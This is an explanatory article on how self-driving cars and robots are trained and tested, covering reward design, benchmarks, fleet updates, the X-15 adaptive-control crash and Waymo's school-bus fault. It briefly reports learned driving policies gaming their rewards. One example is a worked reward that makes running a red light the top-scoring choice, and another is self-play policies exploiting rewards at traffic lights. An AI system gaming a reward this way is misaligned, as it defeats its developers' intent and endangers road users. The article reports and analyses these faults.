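Trial and error with a real car or a heavy robot is dangerous and slow, so developers do most of it in simulation. When Chen and colleagues surveyed the field, they found no report of a network that drove from raw sensor data, was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and performed as well as networks trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning did work for networks already trained by imitation, and for networks that received the simulator's own data about the scene instead of images. Developers therefore often combine the two methods. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), a review of recent driving systems,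 describes a common sequence in which imitation produces a policy for ordinary traffic and reinforcement learning then improves it in rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. If every simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, training may produce a gait that works only at 0.8. Developers deal with this by randomising the physics. Before each run, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, the masses of the robot's parts, the strength of its motors and the delay of its sensors. Writing $\xi$ for these values and $J(W;\xi)$ for the expected total reward, training looks for

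$$\max_W \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,J(W;\xi)\,\big]$$

The policy has to work reasonably well across the whole range of simulated values, which ideally includes those of the real robot. A wide range can make the policy slower or more cautious than one tuned to exact values. It also performs well only on average, so it may still fail at some combinations of values. The method covers only what developers thought to randomise. If they varied friction but always simulated a hard floor, the robot may fall on a thick carpet.

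### Fitting a large model onto a robot

The largest networks are too slow, or need too much power, to run on a robot. Developers can train a large "teacher" network and then a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. For each situation, the student's loss is

$$L = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid o)\, \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o)$$

This uses the cloning loss with a teacher network as the expert. A recording contains only the driver's action, such as "wait", while the teacher might give "wait" a probability of 0.55, from which the student also learns that the decision was close. The teacher can also label any number of situations, including the bad ones the student reaches itself, so it suits DAgger better than a human, who gets tired. Chen and colleagues describe research systems in which the teacher learns from exact simulator data and the student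 learns to reproduce the teacher's driving from sensor data alone.

Waymo uses distillation, which trains a smaller "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", for the networks that drive its cars, run its simulator and evaluate recorded drives. The company says the students retain their teachers' superior performance. But a smaller network that closely matches its teacher on average may still behave differently in rare situations, so tests of the teacher are only indirect evidence of what the car will do.

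### The specification lies in the data and the reward

In a rule-based car, engineers can trace the code for stopping at a school bus to a written requirement. A learned policy has no such code to trace, because training produces the behaviour from the demonstrations and the reward. Its developers may still have written the same requirement, and they can test the finished policy against it.

If half the drivers in a set of recordings roll slowly through stop signs, the loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of one half to rolling through. Choosing the recordings therefore in effect specifies how the network should behave. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet produces far more driving data than the company can store. It keeps a small part, which it selects partly by using triggers for rare events and by comparing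 a network's predictions with what then happened.

A reward function is easier to read, but its consequences can be hard to foresee. Suppose it subtracts 10 points for running a red light and 0.2 points for each second of delay. A 60-second wait at a light then loses 12 points, 2 more than running it, so the policy with the highest score runs the light even though no line of code contains that instruction.

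In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars, on a map of the real city where they hope to use the policies. The policies exploited the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes an even simpler reward, which covered only avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal. This reward needed almost no tuning, but the resulting policy did not account for comfort or its position in the lane, and it became too closely fitted to the drivers it had trained against. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play policies can also drift away from human habits, which makes it harder for people to coordinate with them.

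Developers can correct a reward once they notice such a fault. To see the effect, they have to train again and test the result.

### Tesla, Waymo and Motional

Tesla describes the most fully learned design. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code with one neural network. The network takes in camera images, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In Elluswamy's example, 30 seconds of video from seven 5-megapixel cameras, together with the other inputs, comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two tokens, one for each command.

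Tesla's earlier software had separate modules for perception and planning, which Elluswamy says were easier to debug. His main reason for dropping them is that people's preferences are hard to write as code. A car can brake early and gently for an obstacle or later and harder, and what feels right depends on the speed and the situation. He also shows a car moving into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. To code that choice, a programmer would have to assign numbers to the discomfort of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane. He also argues that information is lost between modules, and that a single network's computing time is more predictable.

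Tesla gave these reasons for its own choice, and it selected the clips. The puddle example also shows that the network must still trade discomfort against risk, but nobody can look up that trade-off any more because it is spread across the weights.

Elluswamy said that by June 2026 Tesla was supplying its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and running driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *让人类交出方向盘* (2026) that Tesla had 476 taxis registered in Texas on 22 September.

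The network can also output the positions of objects, traffic lights and road edges, or a description of the scene in words. Developers use these side outputs in training and to find faults. If the car passes too close to a parked one, they can check whether the network had placed the parked car correctly. But a correct side output does not prove that the steering command depended on it, and neither does a correct picture on the car's screen. In version 15, a network with a billion parameters generates this picture as video, according to *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026).

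Waymo's cars also drive with learned networks. In the foundation model Waymo described in December 2025, one part combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A second, slower part is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, and it helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this part can signal that the car should take another route. A third part, the decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

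The parts exchange two kinds of information: structured data, such as the layout of the road and a list of objects with their attributes, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. During training, error signals pass backwards through all the parts, so the networks learn together. A separate component checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

Waymo and Tesla both train their self-driving systems end-to-end, although Waymo's has three parts and Tesla's is a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the common contrast "Tesla learned, Waymo rules" at least greatly exaggerated. In that article, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many modules it has.

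The contrast looks weaker still at Motional, which abandoned its rule-based planner. Hu says the old rules conflicted and interacted in unforeseen ways, which made them hard to debug and to extend to new places. In the new planner, one network encodes the scene and proposes a limited set of trajectories. A conventional optimisation program adds more, and a second network ranks them all for safety, comfort and similarity to human driving.

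| | Tesla | Waymo | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parts | One network from sensor data to steering and acceleration | Two encoders and a decoder | Scene encoder, trajectory generator and ranker |
| Results that people can read | Objects, road edges and descriptions, as side outputs | Objects, attributes and road layout, which feed the decoder | A set of candidate trajectories |
| Other components | Two computers with copies of the network, which cross-check each other | A separate check on each trajectory | An optimisation program that proposes further trajectories |

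The main difference between Tesla's and Waymo's designs is which intermediate outputs engineers can inspect. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's engineers can compare the list of objects with the actual scene and test that part of the system alone, which helps them locate a fault. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, so they can't predict the trajectory from the list alone, and a car could identify a school bus correctly and still drive past it.

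### Humanoids

A humanoid has to decide what to do and keep its balance, and these two jobs run at very different speeds, so developers usually give them to different controllers. One controller chooses hand and arm movements for a task such as "put the cup in the sink", and another keeps the robot upright. Below both controllers, conventional feedback laws drive the motors.

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 438 articles, describes how learning spread through this stack. Between about 2018 and 2021, robots used ready-made language and vision networks to recognise objects or interpret requests, while hand-engineered software still determined how they moved. Vision-language-action models, which followed from about 2022, take camera images and a verbal instruction and output the movements themselves. Developers typically start with a network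 trained on images and text from the web, which may already represent what a cup looks like, and train it further on demonstrations by robots under human control. The review lists slow inference, heavy computing requirements and too little robot data among the remaining problems.

Figure, a US humanoid maker, used two networks to deal with the speed problem in its Helix model of February 2025. A network with 7 billion parameters interpreted the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters turned the larger network's output into upper-body movements 200 times a second. Figure trained walking separately, by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated humanoids with randomised physical properties. Tesla is adapting the technology from its cars to its own humanoid, Optimus. Elluswamy showed synthetic video of Optimus walking through a factory,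 and Tesla can use such video for training and testing.

### Written planners against learned ones

nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, allows a direct comparison of written and learned planners. Each test is a 15-second simulation that begins with a recorded scene. The planner receives a detailed map and the true positions of all objects, so errors in perception play no part. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, and a collision with another vehicle that is the planner's fault usually reduces it to 0. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, other vehicles respond to the car.

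Dauner and colleagues tested planners on a set of 1,118 scenes called Val14. Their own written planner, PDM-Closed, extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old:

$$\text{acceleration} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

On an empty road, a car at low speed accelerates at nearly $a$, and its acceleration falls to zero as its speed $v$ approaches the target $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply it falls. The last term reduces the acceleration as the gap $s$ to the car in front shrinks towards the safety margin $s^*$.

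PDM-Closed applies this rule with five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 candidate trajectories. It assumes that other road users will keep their speed and direction, simulates and scores each candidate over four seconds, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

It scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. PlanCNN, the best of the earlier learned planners, scored 73 and 72, slightly below the plain car-following rule's 76 and 77. The network that left the road in the earlier example was the best at predicting human trajectories, with 86 points against 42 for PDM-Closed, but it scored only 50 and 54 when it drove. Accuracy on recordings was a poor predictor of driving performance, and Elluswamy warns of the same problem at Tesla.

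Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a version of PDM-Closed that included a network, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lists the winner as "Rule-based + ML refinement". The network was added to improve the accuracy of predictions, which the challenge also scored. It adjusted only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, while the simulator steered the car by the first two seconds, so the written rules determined all of the driving.

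Learned planners have improved a great deal since then. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, give these Val14 scores:

| Planner | How it produces a trajectory | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
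| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by reinforcement, in self-play | – | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between a learned and a written planner | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 93.5 | 80.3 |

GIGAFLOW, a purely learned planner, now beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The imitation planners lose 6 to 7 points when other vehicles react. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) reports a drop from 93.0 to 84.1 for Intent2Drive, a planner that also considers passengers' wishes. CaRL loses less than one point, probably because reinforcement learning had already exposed it to the consequences of its own actions. The human recordings score 93.5 in non-reactive traffic, so when a planner scores a point or two higher, the difference may reflect the scoring formula more than better driving. The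 recordings score lower in reactive traffic because they cannot respond to the other cars.

PDM-Closed also benefits from the benchmark's design. It chooses among candidate trajectories using a method that closely resembles the official score, and the benchmark's reactive traffic follows the same Intelligent Driver Model as those candidates. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with more realistic simulated drivers, the rule-based planners' scores fell.

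On interPlan, a harder set of scenes that often requires lane changes, PDM-Closed scores about 42 points. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave it perfect predictions of what other road users would do, and its score rose only to 47. PDM-Closed is limited mainly by its design, which does not allow it to change lanes. FlowDrive can depart from the lane centre but scores even lower, at 37. Mosaic, which picks the better proposal from PDM-Closed and an extended version of FlowDrive at each step, scores 54.

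In November 2026, Look compared planners under more realistic conditions, using a simulator that generates camera images. He kept the perception part of UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. Nine scored higher than the original planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner, but had no advantage against cars that steered directly at it. The newer learned system WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

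These scores show that rule-based planners can handle varied traffic. They also show that learned planners can match rule-based ones, though it was reasonable to doubt this in 2023. The scores can't be used to rank Tesla against Waymo, because the planners tested are research systems, mostly much smaller than the networks in commercial cars.

### Written walking against learned walking

A model-based walking controller calculates each step from a simplified description of the robot. In one widely used model, the robot's whole mass is a point at a constant height $h$ above the ground, balanced on a foot at position $p$. If $x$ is the horizontal position of the mass and $g$ is gravity, then

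$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{h}\,(x - p)$$

The mass falls away from the foot, and it does so faster the further out it is. If the robot is moving at speed $v$, it can come to rest by placing its foot at

$$p = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

If a humanoid's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and a push sets it moving at 0.5 m/s, the robot must step to a point 15 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass to stop. If it can step at most half a metre ahead, the fastest speed from which it can stop in one step is 1.65 m/s. Engineers can calculate this limit before they build the robot. The calculation assumes that the legs weigh nothing, the robot steps instantly and the foot doesn't slip. More advanced controllers use fuller models and recalculate the motion many times a second, but they still depend on estimates of the ground and the contact forces.

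A learned controller contains no such formula. Its network typically takes in joint angles, the tilt of the body and the commanded speed, and outputs targets for the joints. It can learn to recover from slips and bumps that are difficult to model if the simulator produces them often enough. Psiris and colleagues see the same trade-off in robotics generally. Model-based control works well in structured, predictable places but has to be reprogrammed for new ones, while learned control adapts better but needs much more data and computation.

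A well-known 2019 study compared learned and hand-designed control on ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. Researchers trained the learned controller in simulation with randomised masses and dimensions, and modelled the motors with a separate network trained on measurements from the real robot. With learned control, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with its previous record of 1.2 m/s under a hand-designed controller, and could get up after a fall. These results come from a single robot, and top speed is weak evidence of how often a machine would fall over in a year of work near people.

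Engineers have no equation for the strongest push that a robot with a learned walking controller can withstand. They have to test it by pushing the robot from as many directions as they can think of, thousands of times in simulation and then on the real machine.

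## How a robot with fixed weights can still change its behaviour

If engineers push a walking robot on Monday and again on Friday, it may react differently even though its network's weights are the same. Its action $a = \pi(o, m; W)$ depends on the current observations $o$, the weights $W$, and $m$, which is whatever the software has stored or estimated by then. To repeat Monday's result, the engineers have to restore Monday's $m$ as well as the robot's posture and the push. How hard this is and how well they can predict how far the behaviour can change both depend on what $m$ contains.

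### Memory inside the network

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the old list with the new observation:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t; W), \qquad a_t = g(m_t; W)$$

Training sets the weights in $f$ and $g$, and with them how quickly old observations lose their influence. A version with a single number is enough to show the effect at the school bus. Let $o_t$ be 1 when the camera picks up flashing lights and 0 when it doesn't, with ten steps a second and

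$$m_t = 0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, o_t$$

The car waits while $m_t$ is above 0.5. After a long view of the lights, $m_t$ is close to 1. If a truck then hides them, $m_t$ drops below 0.5 at the seventh step and the car sets off after 0.7 seconds. With 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, it would wait for 6.9 seconds. In both cases the car first waits and then drives, even though the camera shows the side of the truck the whole time.

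A transformer usually takes in the last $K$ observations and calculates how much each should count. If $K$ covers five seconds, an observation from six seconds ago is no longer part of its input. A tester can therefore reproduce its action by replaying the last $K$ observations. With a recurrent network, the tester has to copy the list of numbers it stores between steps or replay everything since the last reset, because an early observation can in principle affect that list indefinitely. Some policies also choose at random among likely actions, so the tester has to reproduce the random numbers too.

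Many recurrent networks keep each stored number between −1 and 1, so the values cannot grow without limit. But engineers can infer little about the robot's movements from this limit. The network may store hundreds of numbers, with no labels to show what each represents, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations. They have more control over how long an unusual observation can affect the robot, because they can use a short window of recent observations or reset the stored numbers regularly.

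### Estimating load and friction

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot a much smaller memory, made up of eight numbers that summarise the conditions it is walking in. The robot, Unitree's A1, weighs about 12 kilograms and walked without a camera.

Training took place in simulation, in two phases. In the first, the simulator supplied 17 true values $e$ that a real robot could not read off directly, including the friction of the ground, the load and the strength of each motor. One network, $\mu$, compressed them into the eight numbers $z$, and the policy used these along with the robot's present state $x_t$ and its previous action:

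$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trained both networks together. The second phase trained another network, $\phi$, to estimate $z$ from the last 50 steps, or half a second, of movements and commands:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\; a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad L = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$$

A walking robot can estimate its conditions from its recent commands and movements, because the same command moves a leg differently on oil or under a heavy load. While the network that makes this estimate, $\phi$, was being trained, a simulated robot walked using $\phi$'s own estimates, including the bad early ones, so that the training data covered the stumbles they caused. DAgger, an imitation-learning method, collects data from the learner's own behaviour for the same reason. On the real robot, the weights of $\phi$ and the policy $\pi$ stayed fixed.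 $\phi$ updated its estimate ten times a second, and $\pi$ used the latest estimate to set new joint targets 100 times a second.

In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training conditions, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, compared with 52.1 per cent when the researchers left out $\phi$. A policy trained to cope with every condition without estimating any of them succeeded in 62.4 per cent. With the true $z$ instead of the estimate, RMA succeeded in 76.2 per cent, so errors in the estimate lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points.

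The real A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip and kept their new values after the gait had recovered. The robot also carried 12 kilograms, although it had trained with loads of no more than 6. Without $\phi$ it rarely fell, but it could not move forward with more than 8 kilograms. It descended a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of attempts, although its training had included no stairs. The indoor comparisons rest on five trials each, so a single run can make the difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

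Kumar soon worked with other researchers to apply the method to two-legged walking and to a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the raw history of movements and commands to a single policy, but the robot walked unnaturally and the policy could run only ten times a second on the A1's computer. Those problems now look like limits of that network and hardware, since by 2024 a group at Berkeley had a full-size humanoid walking outdoors with a transformer that took in the same kind of raw history.

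To reproduce an action of the A1, engineers need the last half-second of states and commands, and the timing of the two networks. The networks run without a shared clock, so the policy may use a fresh estimate in one run and a slightly older one in the next. The last layer of $\phi$ is linear, so the network doesn't limit the range of the eight numbers in that estimate. Engineers could clip each number to the range it took in training and then test the policy across that range in simulation. Ten values for each number would give 100 million combinations, so they would have to test a sample. Clipping might also make the robot less capable, since a load of 12 kilograms was twice the largest in training and may have needed values outside the range.

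### Looking up earlier runs

The memory in Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, grows for as long as the robot works. Their system combines a vision-language-action model with a small correction network. Both have frozen weights in use, and what grows is a bank of recorded runs. At each step the software selects recordings with a similar instruction, looks in them for moments when the camera image resembled the present one, and picks one of the best matches, with a preference for shorter runs. The correction network compares that moment with the present and adjusts the model's action:

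$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t$$

The correction network was trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the next camera image resemble what came next in the recording. When a run succeeds, the software adds it to the bank.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a real AgiBot-G1 robot with four tasks, such as putting a bottle in a box. The unaided model succeeded in 25.8 per cent of runs on average, compared with 50.8 per cent with a bank capacity of 300 and 70.2 per cent with a capacity of 1,000. On the hardest task, storing a packet of napkins in a drawer, success rose from 5.3 to 58.7 per cent. Copying the action from the closest recording succeeded in only 18.2 per cent of runs, which was worse than using no memory. The full gain of 44 percentage points includes the effects of the trained correction network and of recordings made in advance, so the 19-point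 difference between the smaller and larger banks better indicates what extra memory contributes.

Wu and colleagues argue against updating the weights because it needs too much computing power on the robot, risks damaging skills the large model already has, and can lead to sudden failures that are hard to debug. Above all, they want behaviour that engineers can reproduce and audit. They object that a network that keeps training also keeps changing, in ways that depend on everything it has trained on since delivery.

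The experimental evidence for this is thin. The weight-updating method used for comparison scored 26.2 per cent, hardly better than the unaided model, but the version tested trained for only a few steps before each run and then reset the weights, so it could not accumulate anything across runs. The objection about a moving target also applies to the bank, because two robots with identical weights will behave differently after a month in different kitchens. The bank does have a practical advantage, because engineers can copy it to a test robot, look through the recordings and delete a bad one, whereas they cannot easily remove the effect of one example from a set of weights.

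Someone would need to review the bank of recorded runs regularly. When the software stored every run, including failures, performance gradually fell. It now stores only runs that appear successful, based on how closely the final image matches the goal, so a failed run can still get in if its final image looks right. Old recordings can also mislead the robot if someone rearranges the whole table. The bank will grow indefinitely unless there is a rule for discarding entries.

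To reproduce an action, a tester needs the exact contents of the bank on that day, the camera image, the instruction and any random choice among the matches. The correction has a fixed maximum, but this does not translate directly into centimetres, because the software applies the correction to internal numbers that another part of the model then turns into movement. Small corrections also add up. At ten steps a second, one centimetre per step could take the hand 10 centimetres off course within a second. In these tests, the arm's own controller set firmer limits on speed, torque and workspace, which apply whatever the bank contains.

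### Maps and calibration

Wu and colleagues fixed a calibrated camera above the table and anchored the shelf and drawer, which removed two common sources of change from their tests. On a car, knocks and heat can shift a camera slightly, and the software may re-estimate where it points. If that estimate is one degree too far left or right, the car places a pedestrian 40 metres ahead about 70 centimetres from their true position, which can be enough to put them in the lane instead of on the kerb, or the reverse. The same image can therefore lead to a different action after recalibration.

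A new map can also change a robot's behaviour without changing its weights. If a company adds a stop line to the stored map, its cars may brake at a junction they used to drive through.

The map and the calibration are both easy to hold constant in a test, because engineers can save the map version and the calibration values with each result. Calibration is also easy to limit, because it consists of a few numbers with a physical meaning. The software can reject a shift of more than two degrees, for example, and engineers can test the car throughout the permitted range. Possible maps vary far too much to be limited and tested this way. A company can check each new map before its cars use it, but a household robot that draws its own map may start using it before anyone has checked it.

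### Adaptive control

Psiris and colleagues contrast model-based control with learned control, but they leave adaptive control out of their contrast. In adaptive control, a hand-written rule adjusts the controller's parameters during use. The US Air Force was studying adaptive control for aircraft in 1956, and Schoellig and colleagues mention it as one of the ways control engineers used data long before modern machine learning.

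For a simple example, take a car whose brakes deliver only a fraction $\theta$ of the deceleration the controller commands, because of wear or a heavy load. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$. To slow down at a rate $r$, it commands $u = r/\hat\theta$, measures the actual deceleration $d = \theta u$, and corrects the estimate:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \gamma\, u\,(d - \hat\theta u)$$

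If the car slows less than predicted, the bracketed term is negative, so the estimate falls and the controller brakes harder. Suppose $\hat\theta$ starts at 1, the true value is 0.8 and $r$ is 6 m/s². At first, the car slows at only 4.8 m/s². If $\gamma$ is 0.05, the error in the estimate halves in less than 0.4 seconds.

The Lyapunov method works here too. With $V = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta - \theta)^2$,

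$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\gamma\, u^2\, (\hat\theta - \theta)^2$$

This is never positive, so the estimate never moves further from the true value, as long as $\theta$ stays constant and the sensor is right. Proofs for more complicated machines need further conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that their controller keeps the motion bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough.

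To repeat a braking test, a tester has to reset one number, $\hat\theta$. Engineers can also limit its range. If both the estimate and the true value lie between 0.5 and 1.2, the worst case is an estimate of 1.2 when the true value is 0.5. The car then starts braking at 2.5 m/s² instead of 6, and engineers can put that figure into the stopping-distance formula before anyone drives the car. However, if a faulty sensor reports half the true deceleration, the estimate falls and a car with good brakes stops twice as hard as intended.

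### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It reached 108 kilometres, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to have any effect, and returned to dense air within minutes. A gain that suits thin air is much too high lower down. The third X-15 therefore had a self-adjusting control system, the MH-96, which raised its gain until the mechanism driving the tail surfaces was on the verge of oscillating. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how it did this, and their description amounts to

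$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \gamma\,(A_0 - A), \qquad K_{\min} \le K \le K_{\max}$$

where $K$ is the gain, $A$ is the measured size of the oscillation around one frequency and $A_0$ is a fixed reference. The rule needed no data on airspeed or altitude.

The X-15's adaptive control system flew 65 times, and NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rates it better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. But its rule for adjusting the gain depended on a single signal. Turbulence or electrical noise at the same frequency as the oscillation could make the gain fall too low. Large commands from the pilot could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, which made the gain rise too high. On two earlier flights this had briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

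On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15 when the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, one minute after launch and at an altitude of about 27 kilometres. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes, according to the second-by-second account in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr). The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes, and NASA (2015) reports that its designers did not know the commercial motor contained a high-voltage component.

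The noise repeatedly drove the gain down. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, but the software also used the average gain to control the small steering rockets, switching them on when it rose above 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60. The rockets were off for most of the aircraft's time above the atmosphere, and Adams had no indication that they were. He changed to a manual rocket control, apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the nose further from the direction of flight. At 73 kilometres the aircraft was travelling sideways and went into a spin.

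The X-15 came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres, diving upside down. The large commands and fast rotation had hidden the oscillation signal, and the gain was at its maximum. As the air thickened, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees as fast as they could move. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams, the pilot, lost control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft started to break up, and he was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

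Thompson and Welsh partly blame the adaptive system, because it was supposed to work despite such practical complications. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

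The gain had a fixed minimum and maximum. The minimum still gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere, but no single maximum suited both the edge of space and dense air. A maximum that fell as the air thickened would have been safer, but it would have required air data, which the designers wanted to avoid using.

To reproduce the last oscillation, a tester would have to set the gain, the air density, the pilot's commands and the aircraft's rotation together, and could easily miss the right combination. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later review, told NASA that designers relying only on simulation might not have found it. The reviewers used describing-function analysis, an early twentieth-century calculation for predicting when a nonlinear control loop will sustain an oscillation. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky have since reproduced the aircraft's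 behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive controller that comes with a proof.

NASA later designed a simpler adaptive component for its Space Launch System rocket, which works on top of a fixed-gain controller. The component raises the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet, over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

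## How fleets learn: central training and staged updates

Two robots with identical weights can behave differently because their memories, maps and calibration values differ. The weights usually change only when the developer sends out a new version. The developer collects recordings from the whole fleet, retrains the network on its own servers, tests the result and installs it on every robot. Waymo has described this fleet learning cycle in unusual detail, and the history of its 2025 school-bus fault includes most of the stages.

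### Finding the event

According to the chronology in Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the faulty release dates from 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, the day of the Atlanta encounter, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Police issued no citation, but Waymo's field monitoring detected the event. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often than before.

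A fleet that drives millions of miles a week produces more recordings than people could watch, so Waymo uses a set of neural networks called the Critic to search them for anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local residents also report problems. Waymo does not specify in its descriptions how much of each drive a car stores and uploads. Tesla selects recordings partly with triggers for rare events.

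Automatic selection can miss a fault that looks like normal driving. For example, a car that passes a school bus smoothly doesn't set off the triggers for hard braking or near collisions. Engineers also can't tell much from one recording about how common a fault is. In the school-bus case, the rising number of events led them to the cause.

### From a recording to new weights

After the Critic flags an event, labelling programs sort the data into categories, and Waymo generates a better version of the drive to use as training data. For a school bus, the car in the better version might stay stopped until the stop arm folds in. Waymo calls this process its outer learning loop. It resembles DAgger, although Waymo seems to automate much of the work that DAgger leaves to a human expert.

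Waymo runs its inner loop in simulation. The network drives, the simulator and the Critic supply rewards and penalties, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles a week, thousands for each mile driven on the road.

Waymo builds the driving network, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may have the same blind spots, although the company says a good Critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework". If that model poorly represents a stop arm on the far side of a bus, the car may drive past the bus, the simulator may leave the arm out, and the Critic may miss the error. Outside reports don't depend on the model, so they can reveal errors that the Critic misses. The Austin school district counted five incidents in November 2025 that came after a Waymo update meant to stop its cars from passing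 stopped school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Engineers can also misjudge which part of the system caused an event. In the Austin case of 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Retraining the driving network on that recording would not stop an assistant from making the same mistake.

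Waymo's recall report describes only the effect of the November correction, which is that the car no longer gives "getting out of the way" priority over waiting for a school bus. Engineers could have achieved this by retraining a network or editing a rule.

### Tests before release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo, their employer, uses to review a new version. Several of them bear directly on the school-bus fault:

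- Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares the results with those of a reference driver. One such reference is a model of an unimpaired person whose eyes are on the conflict.
- It predicts collisions per million miles from real and simulated events, and compares the figure with human drivers and with its own earlier releases. The second comparison can reveal regressions.
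- It tests compliance with traffic law in prepared scenarios and estimates how often the cars will break each important rule.
- It sets target rates for improper stops and for delays to other vehicles.

The last two criteria can conflict at a school bus, where obeying the law may mean holding up traffic. Cars running the faulty release wrongly put traffic flow ahead of the law. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the review to safety-relevant software updates, so the August release should have gone through it. The tests evidently did not include enough cases in which a car waiting for a bus would calculate that it was blocking traffic. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the original event, which a later section covers.

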